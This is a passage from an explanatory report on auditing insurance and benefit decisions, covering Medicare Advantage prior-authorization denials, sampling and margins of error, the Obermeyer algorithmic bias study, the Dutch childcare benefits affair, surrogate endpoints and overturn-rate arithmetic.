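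The random sample also helps to interpret appeals. From 2014 to 2016, insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed, so applying that rate to all denials would have greatly overstated the errors. Counting only successful appeals would have understated them. In 2018, insurers reversed 86,193 of 1.5 million prior authorization denials after an appeal, or less than 6%. The years and types of cases differ, so this comparison is rough. But within the sample, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful denials three months later.

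### How many cases are enough?

For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of wrong decisions and n is the number of cases reviewed. With 13.3% of 247 cases, the margin is 4.2 percentage points. The inspector general's actual range was wider, from 8.9% to 19.3%, mainly because the auditors took relatively few cases from the insurers with the most denials, to spare them paperwork. Each sampled case from the two largest stood for about 104 denials, while each case from the nine smallest stood for 21. A few heavily weighted cases could therefore move the result. An evenly drawn sample of about 175 would have been just as precise.

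| Denials reviewed | Margin of error if 13% are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50 | 9.3 points |
| 250 | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 4,000 | 1.0 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The total number of denials hardly matters, so 250 cases are about as informative for an insurer with a million denials as for one with 10,000. But the two largest insurers contributed only 50 cases between them, too few to tell which insurers were worst. A second audit of the same size would also have been too small to show reliably whether the problem was getting worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 18%, auditors would need about 820 cases in each audit.

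The report came out in April 2022, two years and ten months after the denials. The auditors had asked for the files in September 2019, so waiting for records accounts for only the first three months. An insurer or regulator could avoid most of this delay by reviewing 60 randomly chosen denials a month. It would have reviewed 250 denials in just over four months, and could add each result to a sequential test.

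A second review has a more basic weakness, because the expert judges the decision by the existing rules. A Dutch expert who applied the all-or-nothing rule correctly would have approved a demand for €10,000 over a missing €500. The HHS Office of Inspector General had a milder version of this problem. Medicare's guidance was unclear about when insurers could add their own clinical criteria, so the auditors could not say whether every denial in the 13.3% was improper. They also relied on the insurers to supply complete files.

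Reviewers make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 5% of denials are wrong, and reviewers recognize 90% of those but also object to 10% of the correct ones. They would report an error rate of 14%, nearly three times the true figure. An auditor can check for such mistakes by giving some files to two reviewers separately, and by mixing in approved requests without revealing the original decisions. The inspector general had some cases reviewed twice, but the sample contained only denials, and the specialists saw the insurers' reasons.

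### Comparing people with the same score

A fault in the software's score may not show in any single file. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that selects patients for extra help, such as attention from dedicated nurses. Their study is the source of the earlier example of cost standing in for the need for care. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th.

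The data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, Obermeyer and colleagues had the score, the information used to calculate it and later health records. They grouped patients by score and compared how sick the Black and White patients in each group were. If a score means the same thing for everyone, Black and White patients who share it should be equally sick on average.

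At the 97th percentile of the software's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The software had learned to predict costs, and costs understated Black patients' needs. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more. They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits.

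Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many Black patients the program was missing. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The percentage of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This simulation changed which patients were selected without changing what the software predicted. Obermeyer and colleagues separately explored alternative algorithms, according to a summary by the health research foundation NIHCM. They judged each one by how much it reduced the extra illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score. What the software predicts matters because two patients with four chronic conditions each can have very different bills. If one sees specialists and costs $12,000 a year, while the other cannot get appointments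 and costs $7,000, software that predicts cost will rank the first patient higher. Software that predicts the number of chronic conditions would rank them equally.

The comparison can fail if the measure of need is also biased. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed, so it may understate illness among people who seldom see one. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also used laboratory results and blood pressure. Even with good measures, the comparison can show only differences between groups. If software cut everyone's rehabilitation short by a week, the groups could still look equally healthy at each score.

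Ruth Alder's insurer could take patients with the same predicted stay of 14 days and compare those who live alone with those who live with someone. If far fewer of those living alone could climb stairs on day 13, the prediction would be missing something important. The auditor would not have to wait for falls or deaths, and the insurer's decision could not yet have affected the result. But outside researchers rarely get the predicted stays needed for this comparison.

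### Linking decisions to later outcomes

To learn whether a decision harmed people, an auditor must connect it with what happened to them afterward. Record linkage does this by matching entries about the same person in different files, usually through an identity number or a combination of details such as name and date of birth. Failed matches can hide harm. If linkage misses a fifth of the hospital stays that follow a denial, the measured readmission rate will be a fifth too low.

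The linked records still need a comparison, and the simplest is an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before launch and compares it with what happened afterward. Suppose an insurer's readmission rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a month for a year, from 20% to 18.8%. The insurer then introduces software, and six months later the rate is 19.2%. The old trend would have brought it down to 18.2%, so there is an excess of one percentage point. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this, because 19.2% is slightly below the previous year's average. However, anything else that changed around the launch, such as a new hospital payment rule, could also have caused the excess.

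A staggered rollout helps separate these explanations. Suppose the insurer introduces the software in Ohio in January and in Indiana in July. Between January and June, the readmission rate rises by two percentage points in Ohio and one in Indiana. If both states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the software added one percentage point in Ohio. This assumption fails if, for example, the insurer chose Ohio first because costs there were already changing.

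The comparison can also go wrong after July. Suppose the software immediately adds one point in Indiana, while its effect in Ohio grows by another point as staff come to rely on it. Both states have the same increase, so an analyst who uses Ohio as the comparison group would find no effect in Indiana. Comparing Indiana with places that have not yet adopted the software is safer, but eventually none are left, so an agency that wants this evidence has to collect it during the rollout.

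### Child protection in the Dutch benefits affair

If a system starts everywhere at once, an auditor can compare the people it affected with similar people it did not affect. Dutch researchers used this approach to study whether wrongful childcare debts had led authorities to take children from their parents.

In October 2021, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that more than 1,100 children of parents affected by the childcare benefits scandal had gone into care between 2015 and 2020. In November 2022, NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022) reported 2,090 children for the longer period from 2015 to June 2022. Both counts came from Statistics Netherlands (CBS), which said it did not know whether the scandal had caused the placements. A temporary law later allowed officials to compare tax, child-protection and court data. Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support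 offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023) says the comparison identified 1,819 children of 1,168 parents, with further court records still to be checked.

These counts helped officials find families who needed support, but officials could not tell from them how many children would have gone into care anyway. Poor and single-parent families are more likely to face child-protection measures, and they were more likely to be victims of the affair. In CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), 44% of the victims studied were in the poorest fifth of households, compared with 11% of other childcare-benefit claimants.

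CBS started with more than 25,000 officially recognized victims. Officials had fully reviewed about 7,500 of their files and established when the first wrongful correction occurred in each. CBS selected people whose first correction fell between 2012 and 2018 to examine the year before it and the three years after.

CBS then looked for claimants who matched each victim on origin, number of children and year. Among these, it chose the one with the closest propensity score, which is a person's estimated probability of becoming a victim based on characteristics such as income, household type, education and unpaid health insurance premiums. This gave 4,100 victims and 4,100 comparable claimants. The table shows the share of households with a court-ordered child-protection measure, which could mean supervision of the family or the transfer of parental authority to a guardian.

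| | Year before | At any time in the three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Matched claimants | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| All other claimants | Under 1% | About 1% |

Victims were about four times as likely to face a measure as other claimants, but no more likely than similar claimants. The increase from 2.6% to 4.0% is also misleading by itself because it compares one year with three. Subtracting the increase among the matched claimants removes this problem and gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6.

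CBS therefore found no evidence that the affair had increased child-protection measures on average. But the 95% range runs from a decrease of about 1.1 percentage points to an increase of 1.3. If the 1.3-point increase applied to all 25,000 victims, it would mean around 325 additional families with such measures. Even that increase would account for only about a third of the measures among the victims studied, so the affair is unlikely to have caused most of them.

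Several features of the data could have hidden a real effect. CBS did not know how much each family had to repay, so it could not distinguish a debt of €1,500 from one of €50,000. If large debts doubled the risk from 4% to 8% for a tenth of families, the overall rate would rise by only 0.4 points, too little for this study to detect. The recorded date was that of the first wrongful correction in the tax authority's system, but collection could start later, and serious problems in a family might take more than three years to develop. Some matched claimants may also have been victims whom officials had not yet recognized, which would make the two groups look more alike.

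Non-victims can also be misclassified as victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on a newspaper investigation that drew on seven sources and internal documents and found that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not really victims. Including them in a study would make any effect look smaller. The CBS study is probably less vulnerable because it used only fully reviewed files, but a study of everyone who received compensation could be badly misleading.

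The independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen came to a much darker conclusion in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). It found that in almost all the families it spoke to, the affair had done enough damage to lead to a child's placement outside the home. Many had lived quietly until debt brought stress, job loss and conflict between parents. The commission thought that stabilizing the families earlier could probably have prevented most of these placements.

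The commission focused on children who had been placed, so its interviews cannot show how often similar families kept their children. Unlike an average, though, they can show how debt damaged a particular family. The two reports also measured different things, because CBS could not separate placements from other child-protection measures. Both reports could be right if the affair seriously harmed hundreds of families without noticeably changing the average. The matched study is better evidence about the overall size of the effect, but it doesn't justify telling any particular family that the affair was not to blame.

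### From insurers' denials to patients' health

The same designs could connect Medicare Advantage denials with readmissions, spending and deaths. Recent research has examined parts of the path from denials to these outcomes. Jones, Benyamine and colleagues (2025), in *Medicare Advantage prior-authorizations are linked to racial disparities*, studied Medicare Advantage members who died in 2019 and examined whether plan rules such as prior authorization helped explain racial differences in their use of home health care. They compared people within the same plan as well as across plans, since a difference could arise because different groups join different plans. They measured the use of care, which is closer to a patient's experience than a denial rate but does not establish that missing care caused harm.

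*Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage* reports interviews with 44 leaders of insurers, companies that manage care after hospital stays, and home health agencies. The agencies' representatives said prior authorization affected patients' access to care and how the agencies delivered it. The study recommends more research to keep these controls from unintentionally harming patients. Interviews like these can help auditors choose which outcomes to examine, but the people interviewed have a financial interest in the findings.

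Unlike a single denial rate, payment records can show whether insurers later reversed a denial. *Variation in medical claim denials* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers initially denied 10.5% of claims for professional services, compared with 7.8% at commercial insurers. After reversals, the final rates were almost identical, at 4.1% and 4.2%. For inpatient care, Medicare Advantage still had the higher final rate, at 8.3% compared with 4.1%. These rates don't show whether patients went without care, because a hospital can lose money on a claim even when the patient received all the necessary treatment.

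A study of patients' health should start with everyone who might need the service, not just those who received it. If an insurer starts approving nursing facility stays only for its sickest patients, hospital readmissions from those facilities will rise even if the care is unchanged. An auditor could avoid mistaking this change in patients for a change in care by following every member who leaves the hospital after a broken hip, whether or not the insurer approves a facility stay.

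This makes the comparison fairer but the effect harder to detect. Suppose an insurer denies 12% of requests, and a denial raises the risk of death within 90 days from 10% to 13%. Among everyone who made a request, the death rate would rise by only 0.36 percentage points. An auditor would need about 110,000 patients in each of two equal groups for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A single insurer might never have that many patients, and a small study that finds no increase in deaths would be only weak evidence that denials are harmless.

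### Obtaining the missing outcomes

Even in a very large study, researchers cannot observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other decision. This is known as the problem of selective labels. An insurer can produce some of the missing evidence by sending a random share of its denials to an independent clinician before they take effect. Within days, it would learn how often the clinician disagrees, including in cases that nobody would have appealed.

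If the clinician can grant the request, random second reviews can also show whether denials affect health. Suppose the insurer randomly sends half of 10,000 denials to second review, and clinicians reverse 13% of those. The auditor should compare all 5,000 patients whose cases were reviewed with all 5,000 whose cases were not. Comparing the reversed denials with the upheld ones would be misleading, because the clinicians probably reversed denials for patients who were already sicker. Only 13% of the reviewed group would get a different decision, so detecting a small effect on health would again take many cases.

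Granting some requests at random would give clearer evidence. In the earlier example, 240 of the 400 patients whose coverage ended could walk unaided at 60 days, but 300 would have been able to if all had received a full stay. Suppose the insurer had extended the stays of 100 of the 400, chosen at random. About 75 of those 100 would have walked unaided, compared with about 180 of the other 300, or 60%. The difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so it would show that ending coverage had probably harmed people.

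Such an experiment gives some patients more care than the insurer would otherwise have approved and takes nothing away from the rest, so it is much easier to defend than denying care at random. It still raises ethical problems, because two people with the same needs would get different treatment by lottery, and the insurer would keep denying care to the other 300 patients while suspecting that this might hurt them. The insurer should tell patients about the experiment, obtain independent ethical review and set a rule for stopping early if harm becomes clear. It should also exclude anyone whose need for care is already obvious and grant their requests.

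Chance sometimes creates a similar experiment in ordinary records. If each request goes to the next available employee, strict and lenient employees should receive similar patients. An auditor can then compare the health of all patients assigned to strict employees with that of all patients assigned to lenient ones. The comparison doesn't work if difficult cases go to particular employees, or if all employees follow the software so closely that their decisions hardly differ.

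### What an audit should measure

Even with random assignment, auditors must still decide which results should trigger an alarm. Feng and colleagues compare several criteria for their hypothetical algorithm that predicts nausea after surgery. The most familiar requires its predictions to be right often enough on average. A stricter one applies the same test within chosen groups of patients. The strictest checks that the predicted risk is not overconfident for any kind of patient.

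An overall average can hide a much higher error rate in a small group. Suppose software predicts that 1,000 nursing-home patients are ready to leave, and 90% of them would recover at home. That could mean 93% of the 900 patients without dementia but only 63% of the 100 with it. Checking against an overall target of 90% would raise no alarm, while checking against a separate target for patients with dementia would. But an auditor who checks many groups has to correct for the extra chances of a false alarm. The strictest test can also flag an error that affects very few people, or one that was there from the start.

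Feng and colleagues also describe an ideal study before choosing which shortcuts to accept. It would include every surgical patient, request the prediction at the same stage before surgery, assign the medication at random and have an expert panel decide who became nauseated. Ordinary hospital records may cover only patients for whom a doctor consulted the software. Staff may also record nausea more carefully in patients the software flagged, which makes its predictions look better than they are. A benefits agency creates the same problem if it looks for fraud only among the people its software selects.

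Using ordinary records is cheaper and raises fewer ethical problems than randomizing, but the auditor has to make assumptions about these biases. Randomization removes some of the biases, though it cannot correct a poor measure of the outcome. Feng and colleagues recommend planning the monitoring before launch, when more options are available. For example, an insurer could save every prediction, including those that employees ignore, and introduce the software in different regions at different times. After a simultaneous national launch, it would have no regions without the software for comparison, and it could not recover unsaved predictions.

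## Which early measures can stand in for later harm?

Even with every prediction saved and the rollout staggered, an auditor has to wait months for readmissions and deaths to appear in the records. Meanwhile, she can track a leading proxy, an early measure that tends to change before anyone can observe the harm. For an insurer that cuts nursing-facility stays short, candidates include the denial rate, the share of denials that people appeal, and how often staff overrule the software.

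A useful proxy changes within days or weeks, is linked to the harm by a known path, and is hard for the operator to improve without reducing the harm. Ruth Alder's ability to climb stairs on the day she left the facility is a good proxy by all three criteria. Her therapist knew immediately whether she could, people who can't manage their own stairs tend to fall on them, and the insurer doesn't write the therapist's notes. The time the insurer takes to answer the phone is a poor proxy, because hiring more phone staff would improve it without preventing falls.

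### Prentice's criterion

Drug researchers call an early measure that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate endpoint, and their experience with such measures is mixed. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives two examples. US regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood sugar, and two years later, results showed it also reduced deaths from heart disease. The regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced visible plaque in the brain, but the drug turned out not to help patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

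In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for whether a surrogate is good enough. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists his four conditions. The treatment must affect the final outcome, it must affect the surrogate, and the outcome must depend on the surrogate. The demanding condition is the last one, that the surrogate accounts for the treatment's entire effect:

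P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. In words, once an analyst knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve her prediction of the outcome.

Suppose an insurer introduces software that answers requests for nursing-facility care faster, and a manager uses the share of requests answered within a day as a proxy for patients' health. That seems reasonable, since patients who get fast answers have fewer readmissions.

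| | Answers within a day | Readmitted after a fast answer | Readmitted after a slow answer | Readmitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 50% | 16% | 24% | 20% |
| With the software | 90% | 21% | 29% | 21.8% |

Faster answers alone would have lowered readmissions to 16.8%, but the software also refused more of the care that patients needed, so readmissions rose. Prentice's condition fails here because patients who get equally fast answers do worse with the software than without it. The manager can discover this only by waiting for the readmissions.

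### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one case. Irregular heartbeats are associated with cardiac death, so regulators approved a drug that suppressed them. In later trials, the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

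The paradox can arise when the treatment does harm by another route, as the heart drug and the insurer's software did, or when something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, attentive relatives may get patients faster answers by following up on paperwork, and may also prevent falls by helping at home. Faster answers for everyone else would then prevent no falls, so they could not offset any harm the software did.

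A surrogate can also mislead when it improves for some patients while the outcome changes for others. Suppose the risk of readmission depends only on how long a patient waits for an answer, so that Prentice's last condition holds exactly. The risk is 20% for waits of up to three days and 35% for a wait of ten days. Everyone used to wait three days. The software now answers 90% of requests in one day and sends the rest to a manual queue that takes ten. The average wait falls from 3 days to 1.9, but readmissions rise from 20% to 21.5%. An auditor who tracked only the average wait would miss the problem, but would notice it by tracking the share of patients who wait more than a week.

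*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) argues that Prentice's criterion and several later ones do not rule out the surrogate paradox. The 2024 guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice."

A proxy that worked in one place may fail in another. An insurer might find in a pilot that patients who can climb stairs at discharge are seldom readmitted, then rely on that finding nationwide. A paper by Hsiao, Parast and Tian describes a way to check how fragile such a conclusion is. The analyst takes the relationship from the pilot, generates many slightly different versions of it, and calculates the effect on patients under each one. If small departures from the pilot turn an apparent benefit into a harm, she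 should not trust the proxy. The method requires a pilot in which somebody measured both the proxy and the outcome, and few agencies have one.

### Lessons from online platforms

Online companies have probably compared early and late results more often than anyone else, because many run over 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that changes that look good early rarely turn out bad later. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

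The exceptions mostly involved pricing, aggressive attempts to earn more from users, and changes in the quality of content. Facebook removed some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

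Ending care early saves money immediately and gives the patient worse care, so it is more like these exceptions than like a typical website experiment. The 95% figure therefore offers little reassurance here. The companies also measured whether users stayed, not whether anyone was hurt.

Sigerson and Cunningham's group found that the best proxy for a later outcome is often an early version of the same outcome, and that more elaborate proxies seldom improve on it. This finding seems useful for benefit decisions. An auditor worried about readmissions within 90 days could start with readmissions within seven days. This would not work for outcomes that rarely occur so soon.

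A surrogate index is a more elaborate alternative that combines several early measures into a prediction of the later outcome. For example, an analyst might use old records to work out how a patient's age, ability to walk at discharge and early readmission predict death within 90 days, then compare the average prediction with and without the software. According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the groups with and without the software must be comparable, the early measures must capture the software's whole effect on deaths (Prentice's condition), and the old relationship between the early measures and deaths must still hold.

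Experts at the workshop were wary of indexes built from ordinary records. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, such methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong. Managers also distrust an index if nobody can explain why it moved. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, so a proxy is best used to decide what to investigate while the slower evidence accumulates.

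### Seven candidates

Insurers and agencies already have, or could easily keep, several measures that might give early warning of later harm. The lags below apply to someone with direct access to the records.

| Measure | Lag | Who holds it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial rate by service | Days | Insurer or its contractor | It falls if doctors stop requesting care they expect the insurer to refuse |
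| Appeal rate | Days to weeks | Insurer; outside reviewers for some cases | It falls when decisions improve, but also when patients give up |
| Overturn rate | About a week after the appeal | Insurer or outside reviewer | It covers only people who appealed, and new documents can change the answer |
| Decision time | Days | Insurer or its contractor | Quick refusals count as good service, and an average can conceal a slow minority |
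| Human agreement with the software | Days, if the insurer saves predictions | Insurer or its contractor | High agreement can mean good predictions or staff who follow bad ones |
| Repeat requests | Days to weeks | Insurer and the facility | Many are routine, and a patient's condition may have changed |
| Complaints | Days to months | Insurer, regulator, facility | Publicity raises them, and many people never complain |

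The denial rate for each service is the best measure to start with because it covers everyone who asked for care and changes as soon as decisions do. It does not show whether the denials were right. *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026) quotes the inspector general's caution that "no specific denial rate is expected or correct."

How often employees agree with the software is an even earlier measure, and it may be the only one of these that shows what the software itself is doing. If employees used to end stays a few days before or after the predicted date, and a year later nearly all stays end on that date, they have probably stopped exercising judgment. An auditor could test this on closed files by showing employees predictions that are deliberately a week too short. If they still agree, their agreement is not evidence that the predictions are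 good. The test would also help settle disputes about who decides. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the contractor naviHealth, says that medical directors, not AI, make its coverage decisions, according to *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* (Snowbeck, 2026).

Repeat requests can be informative when a facility asks again for care the insurer has just refused, but the auditor has to separate these from routine extensions. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* says facilities submit an average of two to four further requests to continue care during a single stay. (LeadingAge represents providers of care for older people, who are paid for these stays.)

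Operators can change several of these measures without helping patients. An insurer could keep its appeal rate low by denying care mainly to people unlikely to appeal, and UnitedHealthcare has worked on predicting who will appeal. Appeal rules also affect the rate. Hospital doctors often phone an insurer's doctor to argue against a denial, but the American College of Physician Advisors reports that insurers are replacing these calls with "informational discussions" that cannot reverse it. Suppose that, of 1,200 denials a month, 216 used to be formally appealed and another 100 were settled by phone. If those 100 patients now appeal instead, the appeal rate rises from 18% to 26%, even though the first decisions are no better or worse than before.

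### What a 95% overturn rate can establish

Appeals deserve more attention than the other measures because someone has reconsidered the individual case. The most detailed recent figures come from the inspector general's June 2026 reports, which cover 19 insurers with 86% of Medicare Advantage enrollees. In June 2024, the insurers denied about 13,500 of 109,400 requests for admission to a nursing facility, which is the 12% denial rate mentioned earlier. Patients and their doctors appealed 2,445 of the denials (18%), and the insurers reversed 2,313 of those (95%).

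UnitedHealth had a large influence on this result. It received 42% of the appeals and reversed 99.7% of them, Healthcare Dive reports. But these figures imply that the other 18 insurers together still reversed about 91%, so the pattern doesn't depend on UnitedHealth.

naviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of them, accounting for more than half of all denials. Its 97% overturn rate is only slightly above the overall rate, so naviHealth stands out more for how often it denied care than for how often insurers reversed its denials.

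To see how little this reveals about denials in general, take 10,000 requests and apply the overall percentages:

- The insurers deny 1,200 requests.
- Patients appeal 216 of the denials.
- The insurers reverse about 205 and uphold 11.
- Nobody tests the other 984.

If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, this gives the range described earlier, from 17% of denials (205 of 1,200) to 99% (1,189). With a as the appeal rate and v as the overturn rate, the share of wrongful denials lies between

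a × v and a × v + (1 − a)

The width of this range is 1 − a, where a is the appeal rate, so it doesn't depend on the overturn rate. At an appeal rate of 18%, the range is 82 percentage points wide.

Plausible assumptions about who appeals narrow the possible error rate only slightly. If people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, the denials that weren't appealed should be wrong no more often than those that were, which lowers the upper limit from 99% to 95%.

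Reviewing a random sample of the untested denials helps far more. Suppose experts review 100 of the 984 and find 30 wrong. Then an estimated 295 of the 984 are wrong, which brings the total to 500 of 1,200, or 42%, with a margin of error of about seven points. Reviewing 100 files would shrink the range from 82 points to roughly 15, and an insurer could do it in a few weeks.

To test whether people who don't appeal mostly have weak cases, a regulator could offer free help with appeals to a random group of people whose requests an insurer has denied. If the appeal rate in that group rose to 50% and the overturn rate stayed near 95%, the additional appeals would be about as strong as the usual ones, which would suggest that they mostly don't. If the overturn rate fell to 60%, the denials that people don't usually appeal would seem much more justified.

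The inspector general is checking more directly, by reviewing medical records for a sample of cases. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024), the project page for the series, lists that review as still in progress and the series as due for completion in fiscal year 2028, which could be four years after the decisions.

### Why insurers reverse denials

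The calculation above assumed that a reversed denial was wrong, which insurers dispute. The trade group AHIP says reversals often happen because a doctor's office supplies information missing from the original request (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). AHIP also objects that the inspector general did not separate administrative denials, such as those for missing documents, from judgments that the patient did not need the care.

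If new documents explained 150 of the 205 reversals, the first reviewer would have made a demonstrable mistake in only 55 of 1,200 cases, or under 5%. If they explained all 205, the lower limit on the reviewer's error rate would be zero.

This is a serious objection to calling the first reviewers incompetent, but a weaker defense of the system as a whole. If the new documents show that a patient met the coverage rules all along, she had to wait for care she was entitled to. The lower limit of 17% still applies to cases like hers. The inspector general's 2022 review also found that insurers sometimes said documents were missing when the file already contained enough to justify the care.

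The insurer may also give in for strategic reasons. Every denial it upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that losing there hurts the insurer's star rating, a public quality score. If few patients appeal, it may be cheaper to concede to all of them than to defend the denials. UnitedHealth's 99.7% would fit either such a policy or very poor first decisions, and the rate alone can't distinguish between them.

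Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher whom Connole interviewed, proposes that insurers state a reason for each reversal. She mentions billing-code errors and changes in the patient's condition as possible reasons other than a bad first decision. Stating reasons would take little work, and an auditor could check a sample of them by comparing the file at denial with the file at appeal. If nothing relevant had been added, the first decision was probably wrong.

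A denial that is later reversed can still do harm by delaying care. Appeals over nursing-facility admissions averaged six days, and 17% took ten days or more, according to LeadingAge. Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, quotes the inspector general on the consequences of such delays: after a brain injury, people who wait longer for rehabilitation recover less function, and extra days in a hospital raise the risk of infections and falls. The number of patients who wait more than a week would therefore be worth tracking separately from the overturn rate.

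### Rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals

*The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion report from the HHS inspector general, covers two kinds of more intensive care at the same insurers in the same month. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities treat patients such as those recovering from strokes or brain injuries. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, often for more than 25 days.

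The table compares the three services using percentages from the reports and appeal rates from KFF. The last three rows are calculated from the first three.

| | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation facility | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Wrongful denials, lower limit | 17% | 13% | 13% |
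| Wrongful denials, upper limit | 99% | 82% | 77% |
| Reversed denials per 1,000 requests | 21 | 72 | 84 |

Ranking the services by overturn rate would have put them in the wrong order for review. Nursing facilities had by far the highest rate, but a patient who requested a place in a long-term care hospital was four times as likely as one who requested a nursing facility to receive a denial that the insurer later reversed. Long-term care hospitals had a lower overturn rate mainly because insurers denied many more requests for them and upheld most of the denials that patients appealed.

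Comparing insurers by overturn rate is just as difficult. CVS Health denied 80% of requests for long-term care hospitals and reversed only 10% of the denials that patients appealed, while Elevance reversed 69%. CVS may have made better initial decisions or been less willing to reverse its mistakes. The independent reviewer's decisions would help show which.

The three largest insurers denied more of this care than most of their competitors. For long-term care hospitals, UnitedHealth denied 71% and Humana 72%, compared with 42% for the 16 smaller insurers combined. For rehabilitation facilities, the three denied between 51% and 66%, compared with 41% for the others. Insurers may reverse so many of their contractors' denials because the two follow different procedures or read Medicare's rules differently, an explanation relayed in TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of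 rehab requests*.

Financial incentives may also affect denials. For-profit plans denied 13% of requests for nursing facilities, while nonprofit plans denied 8%. Most strikingly, the insurers denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some insurers told the inspector general that these residents could get therapy where they lived, or were too impaired to take part in it every day. Those reasons may be sound in many cases, but this group includes people with dementia, who would find it hard to appeal.

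### Recommendations and replies

The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each prior authorization request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. The inspector general also recommended that CMS investigate the differences between insurers and fix whatever was causing the high overturn rate for nursing facilities. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. The inspector general's website lists all five as unimplemented, with an update due on December 7, 2026.

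Insurers mainly replied that the data are old. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which represents Medicare Advantage plans, said that insurers had since eliminated about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. That may spare many patients a nuisance, but the group did not specify in its statement which services benefited. KFF found that in 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage enrollees were still in plans that require prior authorization for nursing-facility stays. The complaint about old data also supports the inspector general's recommendation, since CMS would have newer figures if it collected them.

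AHIP's other reply is stronger. AHIP cites an earlier estimate by the inspector general that original Medicare spent $5.7 billion in one year on inpatient rehabilitation that was not reasonable and necessary. Some requests should be denied, so a regulator who simply pushed denial rates down could replace wrongful denials with wrongful approvals.

### What insurers had to publish in 2026

A CMS rule adopted in 2024 required Medicare Advantage insurers and several other kinds of health insurer to post prior authorization figures on their websites by March 31, 2026. They had to report the percentages of requests they approved and denied in 2025, the percentage approved after an appeal, and the average and median decision times. Insurers report standard and urgent requests separately but combine all medical services except prescription drugs.

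In August 2026 KFF published an analysis of these figures for the largest insurers, which account for 69% of Medicare Advantage enrollment. The insurers denied 12% of standard requests and 10% of urgent ones. Denial rates for standard requests ranged from 5% at Elevance to 17% at UnitedHealth. When patients appealed standard denials, insurers reversed 67% of them, ranging from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to over 90% at Centene. The median decision time was about a day for standard requests and less than half a day for urgent ones.

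These figures arrived at least three months after the decisions, which is quick compared with the inspector general's two years, but they are nearly useless as early warnings about nursing-facility care because it makes up so little of the total. Suppose an insurer handles a million requests a year, of which 25,000 are for nursing facilities, roughly the real proportion. It denies 12% of those and 7.6% of the rest, so its overall denial rate is 7.7%. If it doubles the nursing-facility rate to 24% the next year and changes nothing else, the published overall rate rises only to 8.0%, a change too small to attract notice. At UnitedHealthcare, the overall denial rate stayed flat while denials of care after a hospital stay rose.

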